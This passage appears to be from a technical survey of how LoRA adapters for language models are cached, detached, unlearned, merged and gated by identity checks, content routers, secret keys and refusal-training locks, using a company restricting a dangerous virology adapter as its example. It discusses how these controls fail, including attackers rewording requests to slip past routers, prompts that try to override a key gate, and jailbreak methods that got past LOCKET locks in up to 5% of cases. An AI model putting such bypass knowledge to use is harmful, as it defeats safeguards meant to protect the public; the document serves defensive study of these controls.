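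Labels like these could in theory fail if two different texts produced the same hash, and vLLM recommends a stronger hash function for servers with several customers. If an operator replaced an adapter's weights but kept its ID, blocks cached with the old weights would still match a label based only on the ID. The code also has to apply the labels correctly. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *KVGuard* (2026) both report bugs in popular serving programs that let one request use or corrupt another's cached results.

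Keeping the caches apart also takes memory. *ForkKV* (2026) describes servers that must process the same text and store the results separately for every adapter, until the copies fill the graphics processor's memory. Activated LoRA avoids some of this duplication without affecting the base model's outputs. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so an adapter that switches on at token 500 cannot affect those of the first 499. *Activated LoRA* includes a proof that all the model's internal states before the adapter switches on are identical to the base model's.

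The vLLM extension therefore adds the adapter's ID to the hashes only from the switch onwards. The base model and these adapters can reuse one another's blocks from before the switch. They can't share anything after it, including the short instruction that activates the adapter, so a company that detaches one has to discard that part of the cache.

### Detaching an adapter in the middle of an answer

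In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) switched adapters off partway through answers to speed up a server. They trained adapters for four tasks on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. In one condition, the adapter was on while the model processed the question and off while it wrote the answer, and the server kept the cache. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

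| Model and task | Base model only | Adapter on for the question only | Adapter on throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 6.1 | 37.6 | 44.0 |
| Llama, database queries | 44.0 | 58.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama, medical questions | 45.5 | 46.0 | 52.6 |
| Llama, science questions | 38.0 | 52.6 | 90.0 |
| Mistral, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 10.5 | 48.0 | 54.3 |
| Mistral, database queries | 57.1 | 65.2 | 68.4 |
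| Mistral, medical questions | 47.5 | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| Mistral, science questions | 74.0 | 85.9 | 92.9 |

With the adapter on for the question and off for the answer, Mistral kept 86% of the adapter's improvement on GSM8K. Because the base weights alone generated the answer, this effect must have come almost entirely from the cached keys and values for the question. Llama kept almost none of the improvement on medical questions. The opposite arrangement, with the adapter off for the question and on for the answer, reduced accuracy much more than many of the early switch-offs did.

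If the adapter stays on for the start of the answer, the text it helped write also influences the rest. Of the medical questions that Llama answered correctly with the adapter on throughout, 97.5% needed it for no more than the first four tokens. For GSM8K, 59% needed it for more than 16. Li and colleagues trained a small predictor to choose when to drop the adapter from each request. In their main setting, this skipped the adapter for 51% to 83% of the answer tokens, depending on the model and task, and accuracy stayed within 2.8 percentage points of accuracy with the adapter on throughout.

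The adapter's partial answer can also hurt performance. On database queries, Mistral did worse when the adapter ran for the first two steps than when it stopped before the answer began. The adapter had sometimes started a query that the base model struggled to finish. Li and colleagues chose their settings by average accuracy and do not guarantee that any particular answer will stay correct.

If the company switches off its virology adapter while the model is answering a question, the rest of the answer may be almost as good as if the adapter had stayed on. To prevent this, the company has to stop the answer and discard the cache.

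After the company detaches the adapter, the conversation still contains the text that the adapter helped to write. If the base model processes the conversation again from the beginning, it responds exactly as it would to anyone who had pasted in the same text. The base model is restored exactly, but it can still summarise the adapter's virology advice, translate it or work out the next step from it. To prevent that, the company has to delete those answers from the conversation, along with any saved notes or summaries that the server would add to later prompts.

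## Removing an adapter that later training or other adapters rely on

Detaching an adapter restores the model as it was before the adapter was added. Sometimes a company instead wants to remove one stage of training and keep the later stages. Suppose the virology company trains its adapter in three stages. The adapter first learns to write laboratory reports, then learns one hospital's confidential records, and finally learns to refuse questions about those records. If the hospital then withdraws its permission, deleting the whole adapter would remove the records, but also the report writing and the refusals.

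Sweeney (2026) studies this sequence of skill, memory and safety training in *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars*. The target is the model the company would have had if it had given the same safety training to an adapter that never learned the memory. The usual shortcut, called task arithmetic, is to subtract the weight change made by memory training from the finished weights. This works only if safety training left that change intact.

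### How later training changes an earlier update

The direction of each training update depends on the current weights. Two adapters that start safety training with different weights therefore receive different updates, and the difference between their weights changes during training.

Later training can change what an earlier update contributes to an adapter's final weights. Consider an adapter with two weights, x and y. Both are 0 after skill training, and memory training adds (1, 0). Safety training then takes one gradient step of size 0.1 on the loss ½(x − 4y)². The gradient at (1, 0) is (1, −4), so the step ends at (0.9, 0.4). Without the memory, safety training would have started at (0, 0), where the gradient is zero, and left the weights unchanged. The memory therefore contributes (0.9, 0.4) to the final weights, although memory training added (1, 0).

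Subtracting λ times the original update, (1, 0), leaves (0.9 − λ, 0.4). The best choice, λ = 0.9, removes the x component but leaves 0.4 in y, because every multiple of (1, 0) has a y component of zero.

For the general case, let s be the weights after skill training, m the memory update, and T(w) the weights that safety training produces when it starts from w. The finished adapter is T(s + m), the target is T(s), and

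T(s + m) = T(s) + Jm + an error of order |m|²

J is the matrix of derivatives of T at s, which gives the change in the final weights that follows from a small change in the starting weights. Plain subtraction assumes that Jm equals m. Sweeney proves that if safety training gives Jm a component at right angles to m, subtracting any multiple of m leaves that component in the weights, to within the second-order error. Subtracting Jm leaves only the second-order error, which falls to about a quarter when the update is halved. The proof covers a complete run with AdamW, a common training algorithm that keeps running averages of past gradients. It assumes a smooth loss and the same batches and random seed in both runs.

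### Estimating the correction

Sweeney splits Jm into the original update m and a correction, r = Jm − m, called the process sidecar. In the example, r is (−0.1, 0.4). The method does not compute J for a whole training run but estimates Jm from two endpoints:

Jm ≈ ½[T(s + m) − T(s − m)]

The company already has T(s + m), the finished adapter, so it needs to repeat safety training only once, starting from s − m. In the example, that run starts at (−1, 0) and ends at (−0.9, −0.4). Subtracting this endpoint from the finished adapter and halving the result gives (0.9, 0.4), which is exactly right. The company needs copies of the adapter saved before memory training, after it and at the end, along with the safety data, batch order, seed and training settings.

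A company with all of this could instead run safety training from s, which would take the same resources and produce the target itself. Sweeney edits the finished adapter to preserve features of the particular training run, such as its data order and its fit with the systems built around it. But Sweeney defines the target by the same data order and seed, so it is hard to see what the edit preserves that the target would lack. If the virology company kept the adapter from before the hospital's records, it should probably retrain from there.

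### Tests with planted secrets

Sweeney tested the method on three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Each model had 20 trials, and each trial trained one rank-8 adapter through all three stages. During memory training, the model learned 64 random codes, each paired with a project. During safety training, it learned to refuse prompts about those projects. After each edit, one test checked whether the model still gave the true code a higher probability than 31 decoys, and another measured how strongly it preferred refusal over compliance. A refusal score of 0 matches the unedited model, and 1 matches the target.

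Each edit subtracted λm + γr. A fixed rule selected λ and γ from 24 combinations. It discarded those that exposed the codes or damaged the skill, then took the one with the strongest refusals on validation prompts. The same rule selected λ for plain subtraction, with γ fixed at 0. The table gives the sidecar's average lead in refusal score.

| Model | First evaluation | Repeat with new seeds |
|---|---|---|
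| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.438 (20 trials) | 0.402 (20 trials) |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.334 (20 trials) | 0.235 (20 trials) |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.347 (20 trials) | 0.323 (20 trials) |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | – | 0.354 (10 trials) |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 0.283 (11 trials) | – |

The sidecar edit beat plain subtraction in all 60 trials on the three small models, and in every repeat and larger-model trial. Its advantage was in keeping the refusals. Both edits hid the codes from the test about equally well, with an AUC of about 0.54. AUC is the probability that a test ranks a true item above a false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

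The expansion explains only part of that advantage. It predicts that λ and γ are both close to 1, but on the 1.5-billion-parameter model the rule always selected a γ of 2 or −0.5, the two ends of the range, and a negative γ moves the weights in the opposite direction from the theory. When Sweeney kept the coefficients equal, as the expansion implies, and searched 24 values, the edit trailed the free search by an average of 0.25. Plain subtraction trailed it by 0.37, so the theoretical direction accounts for roughly a third of the gain. Sweeney attributes the rest to curvature that the first-order expansion ignores, but the curvature met the theorem's conditions in only three of the eight trials checked.

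Sweeney leaves several cases open, including higher-rank adapters, multiple memories, repeated rounds of safety training and deliberate attempts to extract the codes. Ranking a code among decoys also can't show that the capability is absent. Showing that would require trying to recover the codes by fine-tuning.

### When only the finished weights remain

A company that kept no earlier copies might try unlearning, which trains the finished model not to produce the unwanted material. The simplest version, gradient ascent, takes training steps that make the material less likely. In Sweeney's trials, it made the codes harder to extract but ruined the model's refusals. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, refusal strength moved away from the target by an average of 43 times the original gap. Such a large multiple suggests the original gap was small, so recovering another third of it may change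 few answers.

A more general obstacle is that the effect of unlearning depends on the order of training, as Yu, He and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. They trained five models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the same four datasets: general instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics and refusals. They varied only the position of the refusal data in the sequence, then applied the same unlearning to the refusals. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusing by 14.9 when the refusal data had come first and by 2.9 when it had come last. In nearly every comparison, unlearning was slowest for whatever the model had learned most recently.

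The order also affected how thoroughly the model forgot. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a model a refusal and two wordings of the same unsafe answer, in each of the six possible orders, then made it unlearn one of the unsafe wordings. In two orders, both unsafe wordings became less likely than the refusal. In the other four, only the targeted wording's probability fell.

For linear regression, two models trained on the same data in different orders provably move apart exponentially fast under gradient ascent, so at most one can stay close to a model retrained without the unwanted data. An unlearning method that uses only the finished weights and the data to forget can't determine the training order, so it can't work for both models. The result does not cover methods that use the remaining data or that prepare for deletion during training.

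### Switching off everything that came later

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, prepare for deletion by controlling which training data can affect which adapter weights. They divide the data into slices and train the adapter one layer at a time, starting at the top of the model. They train the top layer's adapter weights on slice 1, then freeze them and train the next layer's weights on slices 1 and 2, and so on down the model.

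To delete slice 3 of five, the operator switches off the adapter weights in the third layer trained and in every layer trained after it. The remaining weights were finished before slice 3 entered training, so the removal of slice 3 is exact. But the adapter also loses what it learned in those layers from slices 4 and 5, and deleting slice 1 disables the adapter entirely.

The remedy is to train extra copies with the slices in rotated orders. A copy trained in the order 4, 5, 1, 2, 3 loses only its last layer when someone deletes slice 3. If someone also deletes slice 1, that copy keeps two layers, while the copy trained in the original order keeps none. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues show that a company never needs more copies than slices to get the best deletion performance, though each copy requires another training run.

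For the virology company, this means training as late as possible on the material it is most likely to have to delete. If it had trained on the hospital's records last, after the refusals, it could have restored the copy saved just before that step.

### Several adapters at once

Companies also add capabilities side by side, with a separate adapter for each. Within a single layer, the adapters' contributions add up, since the layer computes Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x. Their effects do not add up across layers, because the adapters in earlier layers change the input to later ones.

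Consider a model with two layers that each multiply their input by 1. A virology adapter adds 0.1 to both multipliers, and a chemistry adapter adds 0.2. For an input of 1, the outputs are as follows.

| Adapters attached | Output | Change from base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Virology | 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 | 0.21 |
| Chemistry | 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 | 0.44 |
| Both | 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69 | 0.69 |

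Together the adapters change the output by 0.69, but their separate changes add up to 0.65. The extra 0.04 comes from one adapter acting on the other's output, so it can't be attributed to either adapter alone. This gap grows with depth. With 32 layers and adapters a tenth as strong, adding 0.01 and 0.02 per layer, the joint change is 25% larger than the sum of the separate changes.

Detaching the virology adapter also removes its interaction with the chemistry adapter, which leaves an output of 1.44. If the company trained the chemistry adapter on its own, this is exactly the model it trained. If the company instead trained the chemistry adapter with the virology adapter attached, aiming for an output of 1.69, the chemistry adapter learned to add only 0.2 because the virology adapter already added 0.1. Trained alone for the same output, it would have learned to add 0.3. Removing the virology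 adapter then leaves an output of 1.44, whereas a model trained without it would give 1.69. Detaching both adapters still restores the base model exactly.

Some training methods create this dependence deliberately, including methods that train two adapters together and then discard one. *ReGRA* (2026) trains an ordinary adapter, then trains a second on top of it and encourages the second update to be orthogonal to the first. The two adapters are meant to complement each other, not to work alone. Because the second is trained with the first in place, removing the first leaves the base model and the second adapter in a combination that was never trained, even if the updates are perfectly orthogonal.

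### Combining adapters for different subjects

Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, tested whether orthogonality stops separately trained adapters from interfering with each other. Their system, DoRA-RBAC, is meant for organisations whose users are allowed to see different subjects. It uses DoRA, a variant of LoRA that stores the direction of an update separately from its size. Each subject has a "manager" adapter, trained on top of a frozen base model and a frozen shared adapter. For a user with access to several subjects, the system merges those subjects' managers into one adapter by averaging either the updates themselves or their directions and sizes separately.

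On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, activating a single manager raised average accuracy on three subjects from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 0.7% to 12.4%. With two or three managers merged, accuracy was about 0.5%, no better than with none. The two merging methods gave almost identical results. The angle between the updates predicted when the methods would agree, but not how well the merged adapter would work. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues suspect that the interference arises in the model's later, nonlinear processing, which this angle does not capture.

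The size of the loss from merging is uncertain, because another of the paper's results puts a single manager's gain on SimpleQA at only about 1 percentage point. Merging did less damage in *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025), which compared accuracy with the right adapter for a subject against accuracy with one for other subjects. For users with two SimpleQA subjects, the difference was 18 percentage points with merged adapters, 20 with both adapters active and 59 with a single adapter trained on both subjects. Activating more than two adapters at once caused what Jayaraman and colleagues call "catastrophic performance degradation". Adapters trained separately have not been optimized to work together, unlike modules that a developer trains jointly from pretraining onward.

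Training one adapter for each combination of subjects works best and makes removal simple, but it requires many more training runs. Ten subjects have 1,023 possible combinations. To withdraw one subject, the company discards the 512 adapters trained on it and keeps the other 511. In practice, the company would need adapters only for the combinations its users have.

With DoRA-RBAC, the company withdraws a subject by building a new merged adapter from the remaining managers. These managers did not learn from the withdrawn one, so they have not adjusted to it. But anything the shared adapter learned about the subject stays, and removing that adapter would disrupt every manager because they all rely on it.

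Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues also ran a membership inference test, which uses a model's confidence in a text to guess whether the text was in its training data. With a subject's manager active, the test distinguished that subject's examples from others with an average AUC of about 0.65. They conclude that keeping subjects in separate adapters does not guarantee privacy. Jayaraman and colleagues, who introduced this use of the test, got scores mostly close to 1 and take these high scores as confirmation that the system activates the right adapter and keeps the subjects apart.

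Both readings are reasonable because the test detects memorised training data. An auditor can use it to confirm which adapter is running, and a user with access to the adapter can use it to learn which documents the adapter was trained on. Neither use measures how much of that data remains after removal, since the test runs with the subject's adapter on. To check a removal, a company could repeat the test after removing the manager's adapter and compare the score with that of a model that never had it.

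### One adapter for each edit

Interference between adapters disappears if the model never uses two at once. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) applies this to corrections of individual facts. Its system, SoLA, trains a separate rank-4 adapter for each edit and then freezes it. It also stores a key, the model's internal vector for the last token of the question. For each new question, SoLA finds the nearest stored key. It uses that key's adapter if the distance is below 0.01, and otherwise runs the base weights alone.

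SoLA chooses which adapter to use at the first layer that has adapters, before any of them has acted. Removing one edit therefore leaves the other edits' keys and adapters unchanged. An earlier system, MELO, groups edits into clusters and keeps adjusting the clusters as edits arrive. Luo and colleagues found that the more MELO adjusted its clusters, the more often it later picked the wrong adapter. In a test that reclassified US Supreme Court documents, SoLA scored 97% on edited documents and 95% on others, compared with 96% and 92% for MELO, so keeping the edits independent did not reduce accuracy.

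To undo an edit, the operator deletes its key. Luo and colleagues show five examples of edits, and deleted the keys for four of them. The model went back to its original wrong answers on those four and still gave the corrected answer on the fifth. For instance, the base model placed the star Nu Cancri in the constellation Hydra, the edited model answered Cancer, and after the deletion the model answered Hydra again. Five examples are too few to establish a success rate, but the model should normally answer a question from its base weights once the key is gone.

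Deleting the nearest key may not return a question to the base model if the question lies close to more than one key. Another edit's key may still be within 0.01, and SoLA would then use that edit's adapter. An operator should therefore check which adapter, if any, SoLA uses for the question after a deletion, especially if several edits concern the same subject. Deleting a key leaves its adapter's weights in storage.

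SoLA's edits are independent, which limits what they can do together. If one edit corrects the name of a virus's host and another corrects where that host lives, SoLA applies at most one of the two adapters to a question that needs both facts. The company could train a third adapter on both corrections, but it would then have to remove or retrain that adapter whenever it withdrew either correction.

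## Gates that decide which requests reach an adapter

SoLA picks an adapter by comparing each question with its stored keys, so the same question gets the same adapter no matter who asks it. An identity gate instead checks the user's account, permission or secret key against what the company has already recorded. A content gate classifies the request by subject, usually with a trained model, and is sometimes wrong because it infers the subject from the wording.

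Most content gates are routers, which are designed to choose the adapter likely to give the best answer, not to restrict access. A perfect router would send every virology question to the virology adapter, including those from people the company is worried about. To restrict access, a content gate would have to separate harmless virology questions from dangerous ones, but a hospital and a would-be attacker can ask the same question in the same words.

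Companies also train models to refuse certain requests, but a model that refuses still runs the weights that hold the ability. Training has only made a refusal the most likely output, and rewording the request may change that. When a gate is closed, the server computes the answer without the adapter's weights, so rewording the request cannot bring them into use.

| Control | What it depends on | What runs when it blocks a request | How it fails |
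|---|---|---|---|
| Identity gate | Account, permission or key | The base model or a permitted adapter | Stolen credentials, wrong settings, or a path that skips the check |
| Content gate | The text of the request | The base model or another adapter | The gate misjudges the text |
| Trained refusal | The model's own response to the text | The whole model, including the ability | A prompt gets an answer anyway |

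### Permissions for each adapter

*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) combines a router with an identity gate. It divides an organisation's documents by who may read them and trains a separate adapter on each group, so that each adapter has the same access rules as its documents. A text encoder turns each question into a vector, and a statistical model ranks the adapters by how well the question matches their documents. The system then excludes the adapters the user may not use and attaches the highest-ranked of those that remain.

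In a hospital example, a cardiologist and a member of the finance office both ask what the average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist can access appointment notes and patient records, so the answer is based on what patients paid. The finance office has access to payroll and supply spending instead, and gets an answer about the hospital's costs.

The router's first choice was the right adapter only 69% to 81% of the time, depending on the base model. That accuracy would be far too low for a security check, but a mistake here can only send the request to another adapter the user is allowed to use. The answer may be worse, but it won't come from a restricted adapter.

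Fleshman and colleagues tested the system on pages from 21 websites, treating each site as a separate access category with its own adapter. They gave the model the first half of a page and measured its perplexity on the second half. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step, so a perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction.

| Base model | Site's adapter allowed | Site's adapter withheld | Before deleting the pages | After deleting the pages |
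|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 4.2 | 16.1 | 2.9 | 13.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.1 | 68.0 | 1.7 | 25.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9 | 28.2 | 1.4 | 15.4 |

The second column is higher than the fourth because it includes the router's mistakes, whereas in the deletion test the researchers picked the adapter themselves. In the third column, the router uses another site's adapter instead, which may predict the page worse than the frozen model would alone. So part of the increase could come from using an unsuitable adapter, not from losing the right one.

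The guarantee doesn't depend on these figures, since a withheld adapter takes no part in the computation. But it covers only the adapter's weights, not every fact in the documents it was trained on. Two of the 21 sites belong to British newspapers, the *Daily Mail* and the *Express*, which often cover the same events, so a reader without access to one newspaper's adapter may get the same story from the other's. If the virology company also offers an open biology adapter trained on some of the same papers, users blocked from the virology adapter may still get those papers' content from the biology adapter.

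Combining several adapters may not help a user who has several permissions. Fleshman and colleagues averaged the router's top two adapters, and for three of the four models this gave higher perplexity than withholding the right adapter altogether. With Llama 2, perplexity was 19.5 with averaging and 15.2 with the right adapter withheld. The merged adapters for users with several subjects in *PermDoRA* had much the same problem.

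To delete a document, the organisation retrains the one adapter that was trained on it, using the rest of that adapter's documents. The deletion is exact because the new adapter is not trained on the deleted text. Fleshman and colleagues estimate that this takes up to 80 times less computing than repeating fine-tuning on the whole collection. Smaller groups of documents reduce the computing needed for each retraining, but they give the router more adapters to distinguish. The organisation has to keep the remaining documents, and it should refit the router if any deleted documents were used to build it.

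### Testing whether the permissions hold

Jayaraman and colleagues use the term "access advantage" for how much better a model performs on a subject's material for users with access than for users without. The accuracy comparison and the membership inference test in *Permissioned LLMs* are two versions of this general measure. The gap between the second and third columns of the AdapterSwap table is the same kind of comparison, scored by perplexity.

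An access advantage near zero suggests a fault, which could be that the gate lets everyone in or that the adapter learned nothing. A large advantage shows that vetted and unvetted accounts get different treatment on average, but a few accounts may still have the wrong settings. Suppose the virology adapter raises accuracy on a test from 10% to 60%, and one of 1,000 unvetted accounts has access by mistake. Average accuracy for unvetted accounts is then 10.05%, an increase too small to notice.

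If blocked requests go to the plain base model, the company can run a stricter test by comparing the outputs with those of an untouched base model, as it would after detaching an adapter. It can repeat the comparison for each type of account and each route into the system.

### A key at the start of the prompt

The identity check can also take place inside the model. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) gives authorised users a secret key to put at the start of their prompts. The basic version has a revealing adapter, trained on an organisation's original documents, and a defended adapter, trained on the same documents with personal details masked. The organisation's private tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, treats the whole key as one token. The public version of the tokenizer doesn't contain that token.

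The server handles each request in two passes. In the first, it runs the frozen base model without any adapter and takes the internal vector h at position 1, straight after the marker that begins every text. A small trained network turns h into a probability pᵢ for each adapter, and the server picks the highest:

a* = argmax pᵢ(h)

In the second pass, the server removes the key from the prompt, attaches adapter a* and generates the answer. Shaaban and Elmahallawy call this hard routing because the server uses one adapter for the whole request and never blends adapters.

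The key's position matters because later tokens never affect earlier ones, so the vector at position 1 depends only on the opening marker and the key. Nothing later in the prompt, such as an instruction to ignore the rules or the real key in the wrong place, can change which adapter the server picks.

The researchers tried 3,922 prompts on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In 550 of them the correct key was in position, and in the rest it was missing, altered or misplaced. The gate chose the intended adapter every time. Many of these prompts repeated the same test, however, because the choice depends only on the token at position 1. A second experiment was more informative because it covered every input the gate can receive. The researchers put each of the 128,259 tokens in the vocabulary at position 1, and only the key activated the revealing adapter.

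Each newly trained gate needs the same check because, although the architecture guarantees that later text has no effect, the network has to learn to reject every wrong token. For this, its training data had to include randomly chosen tokens and those that earlier versions had come closest to accepting.

The trained network seems to add little, because the tokenizer has already matched the key exactly by the time the network runs. The server could look up the token in a table and make the same choice without any training. Shaaban and Elmahallawy argue that their gate applies the policy inside the model's own processing and can work alongside ordinary permission checks, but a lookup table could do that too.

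An attacker has almost no chance of guessing the key. It has 20 characters drawn from 62 letters and digits, which gives about 7 × 10³⁵ possibilities, so a billion guesses would have about a 1 in 7 × 10²⁶ chance of finding it. A stolen key works until the organisation replaces it by creating a vector for a new key and refitting the small network. The base model and both adapters stay as they are. But a key belongs to an adapter or a group of users. If 50 laboratories share a key and the organisation wants to exclude one of them, it has to send the other 49 a new key, whereas with separate accounts it could close only that laboratory's account.

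### What a blocked user still gets

Shaaban and Elmahallawy acknowledge that their system controls which adapter answers a request but not what that adapter has learned. Users without the key get the defended adapter rather than the plain base model, and that adapter was trained on masked versions of the same documents.

One test masks a person's name in a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights and has the model choose among 50 candidates, so random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

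| Model | Correct name with the key (%) | Correct name without the key (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 29.4 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 22.7 | 5.3 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 65.8 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 46.0 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 52.6 | 7.5 |

The rates without the key are well above 2%, but that alone doesn't prove a leak, because the rest of the judgment may make some names more plausible than others. When the smaller Llama model generated 15,000 pieces of text, 46 personal details from the training data appeared with the key and 3 without it.

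Masking did less to hide which documents the organisation had used. A membership inference test on the same model had an AUC of 0.69 with the key and 0.63 without it (0.5 is chance). Masking removes names, but the defended adapter still learns the rest of each document. Training the defended adapter with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single document, lowered the score to 0.50.

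If the virology company sends blocked requests to the base model, neither adapter can leak anything to unvetted users. If it wants to give the public some specialist help, it can train a second adapter for them, but it should train that adapter only on material it would be willing to publish.

### Routers that read the request

*Adaptive Minds* (Shekar and Krishnan, 2026) uses the base model as the router. The model reads a short description of each adapter and picks the one that suits the request. With 30 adapters, it chose a suitable adapter for 59 of 60 questions (98.3%), compared with 32% for keyword matching. Some questions had several suitable adapters, and any of them counted as correct.

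The researchers wrote these questions by hand and included obvious clues, such as the word "regex" in requests about regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. Even for questions of this kind, the true error rate could be between about 0.3% and 9%, because the sample had only 60 questions. The researchers also tried the router on six sets of requests that were not written to test it.

| Requests | Sent to the matching adapter (%) |
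|---|---|
| Hand-written routing test | 98.3 |
| Shell commands | 97 |
| Sequence diagrams | 96 |
| Regular expressions | 94 |
| Removing personal data | 93 |
| Questions to translate into SPARQL, a database language | 23 |
| Requests that need a call to a software function | 1 |

The last two sets contained none of the words that the router associates with the adapters. One of the SPARQL questions was "Who was Caspar David Friedrich's student?" Shekar and Krishnan argue that the base model is right to answer this itself, because a person who asks it wants a name, not a database query. That is reasonable for a helpful assistant, but it also means the router depends heavily on the user's wording. The paper also reports 95% accuracy for the router on the same SPARQL benchmark and does not explain why the two results differ.

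A router can choose a sensible adapter and still make answers worse. On 198 graduate-level science questions, routing cut one model's score from 33.8% to 13.1%. The router had sent 168 of the questions to an adapter trained to write long explanations, and that adapter often didn't give the answer in the format the scoring program required.

Cassano, Brzozowski and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Adapter Routing with Fine-Tuning Task Embeddings*, built a router called ARIADNE that doesn't consult the language model at all. A separate text encoder e turns questions from each adapter's training data into vectors. ARIADNE averages these in batches to get five typical vectors, or centroids, for each adapter. It encodes a new question x in the same way and chooses the adapter with the nearest centroid c:

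i* = argmaxᵢ max_c cos(e(x), c)

ARIADNE picked the right adapter for about 85% of questions across 23 tasks. Accuracy rose to 89.7% with 44 tasks, apparently because most of the added tasks were easy to tell apart. The number of adapters seems to matter less than how similar they are.

Cassano and colleagues describe four types of failure:

- **Overlapping subjects.** SQuAD 1 and SQuAD 2 are two versions of a reading test. ARIADNE sent every SQuAD 1 question to the adapter for SQuAD 2.
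- **Scattered questions.** One test, ANLI, consists of questions written to fool language models. They have little else in common, so their vectors are spread out, and accuracy on the first two parts was 46% and 38%.
- **Misleading form.** ARIADNE often sent questions that need several steps of reasoning to an adapter for trivia because the wording was similar.
- **Identical templates.** This affects GRACE, a variant for adapters whose training data is unavailable. GRACE compares the adapter's output probabilities with the base model's to reconstruct typical training prompts. Adapters trained with the same instructions yield nearly the same prompts, so GRACE can't distinguish them. Its accuracy ranged from 42% to 62% across three base models.

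These errors reduced accuracy surprisingly little. On SQuAD 1, the wrong adapter scored 64%, compared with 75% for the right one. Over all 23 tasks, a small Llama model with ARIADNE kept 97.4% of the accuracy it had when it was always given the matching adapter. ARIADNE is therefore a good router, but these results are a problem for access control. When two adapters are similar enough to confuse, blocking one may leave most of its ability available through the other. Before restricting its virology adapter, the company should test how well its biology and medical adapters answer the same questions.

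### What a 1% error rate means

A router that misroutes 1% of requests is more accurate than either of these systems, but it still sends 10,000 out of every million to the wrong place.

The errors also add up for a single user. If each try has an independent 1% chance of reaching a restricted adapter, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. After 500 tries it is more than 99%.

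Real attempts are not independent. ARIADNE always makes the same choice for the same text, so repeating a failed request doesn't help, but a wording that works will keep working until the company changes the router. Errors also cluster by task. ARIADNE was wrong on every SQuAD 1 question and right on every question in half of the other tasks, so few users would see its average accuracy of 85%. Someone trying to get past a content gate can also learn from each failure, reword the request and share what works.

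Accuracy on ordinary requests is therefore a poor guide to security, which depends on how the router handles people who are trying to mislead it. The gate with the secret key had a limited number of possible inputs, so the researchers could try all of them, but nobody can do that for a router that reads free text.

A content gate can also block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose 100 of a million requests are dangerous, and a classifier misjudges 1% of both the dangerous requests and the harmless ones. It blocks 99 dangerous requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. The company can make the classifier more lenient, but more dangerous requests will then get through. It might reasonably check who may use the adapter, and also use the classifier to choose which requests its staff should review.

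### Adapters that lock a feature

Gating a virology adapter does not restrict virology knowledge already in the base model. He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) therefore reverse the design in *LOCKET*, where the base model has all the abilities and each adapter makes it refuse one of them. (Shaaban and Elmahallawy's system, also called LOCKET, is unrelated.)

The intended use is a commercial service whose customers pay separately for features such as mathematics or database queries. The service looks up what the customer has paid for and attaches the locking adapters for everything else. The gate checks identity, but the adapters it attaches are trained to make the model refuse.

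To train a lock for mathematics, the researchers pair each problem with a standard refusal and with its correct answer. They then look for a small disturbance δ to the model's internal values that makes it as likely as possible to answer. With that disturbance in place, they train the adapter to lower the loss

−log P(refusal) − log(1 − P(correct answer))

The first term rewards refusing and the second penalises answering. This method, called latent adversarial training, is meant to produce refusals that survive unusual prompts, since a prompt that gets around a refusal must also change the model's internal values. Another part of the loss keeps the model's output on general conversation close to the base model's.

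A customer who has bought one feature out of four needs three locks at once, and simply adding them together goes wrong. All the locks push the model towards refusing, so the combined push is too strong, and the model answers every prompt with "Sorry, sorry". He and colleagues prevent this by limiting the size of the combined update. They measure size by the spectral norm, which is the most that a matrix can stretch any input. In each layer, the limit is

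limit = τ × (largest norm of any single lock)

where τ is a constant between 0 and 1. If the sum of the locks exceeds the limit, the system scales it down to fit. For example, suppose three locks have norms of 2, 2.5 and 3, and their sum has a norm of 6. With τ = 0.8, the limit is 2.4, so the system multiplies the whole sum by 0.4.

With up to four features locked, the model refused every ordinary request for a locked feature, and accuracy on the other features fell by no more than 7 percentage points. The largest losses came from the overlap between mathematics and general knowledge. The general knowledge test includes mathematics questions, so locking either feature affected the other. The locks became less reliable beyond four features. With six or seven locked, the model still answered up to 12% of questions correctly on some locked subjects, although with eight locked it answered none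 correctly.

The researchers also tested the locks with several established methods for getting past refusals. At most 5% of these prompts got a response without a refusal, compared with up to 97% for models trained to refuse unless the prompt contained a password. A company that sells mathematics help might accept losing 5% of sales to people who bypass the lock. The same failure rate would be much more serious for dangerous virology, where one good answer could be enough to cause harm.

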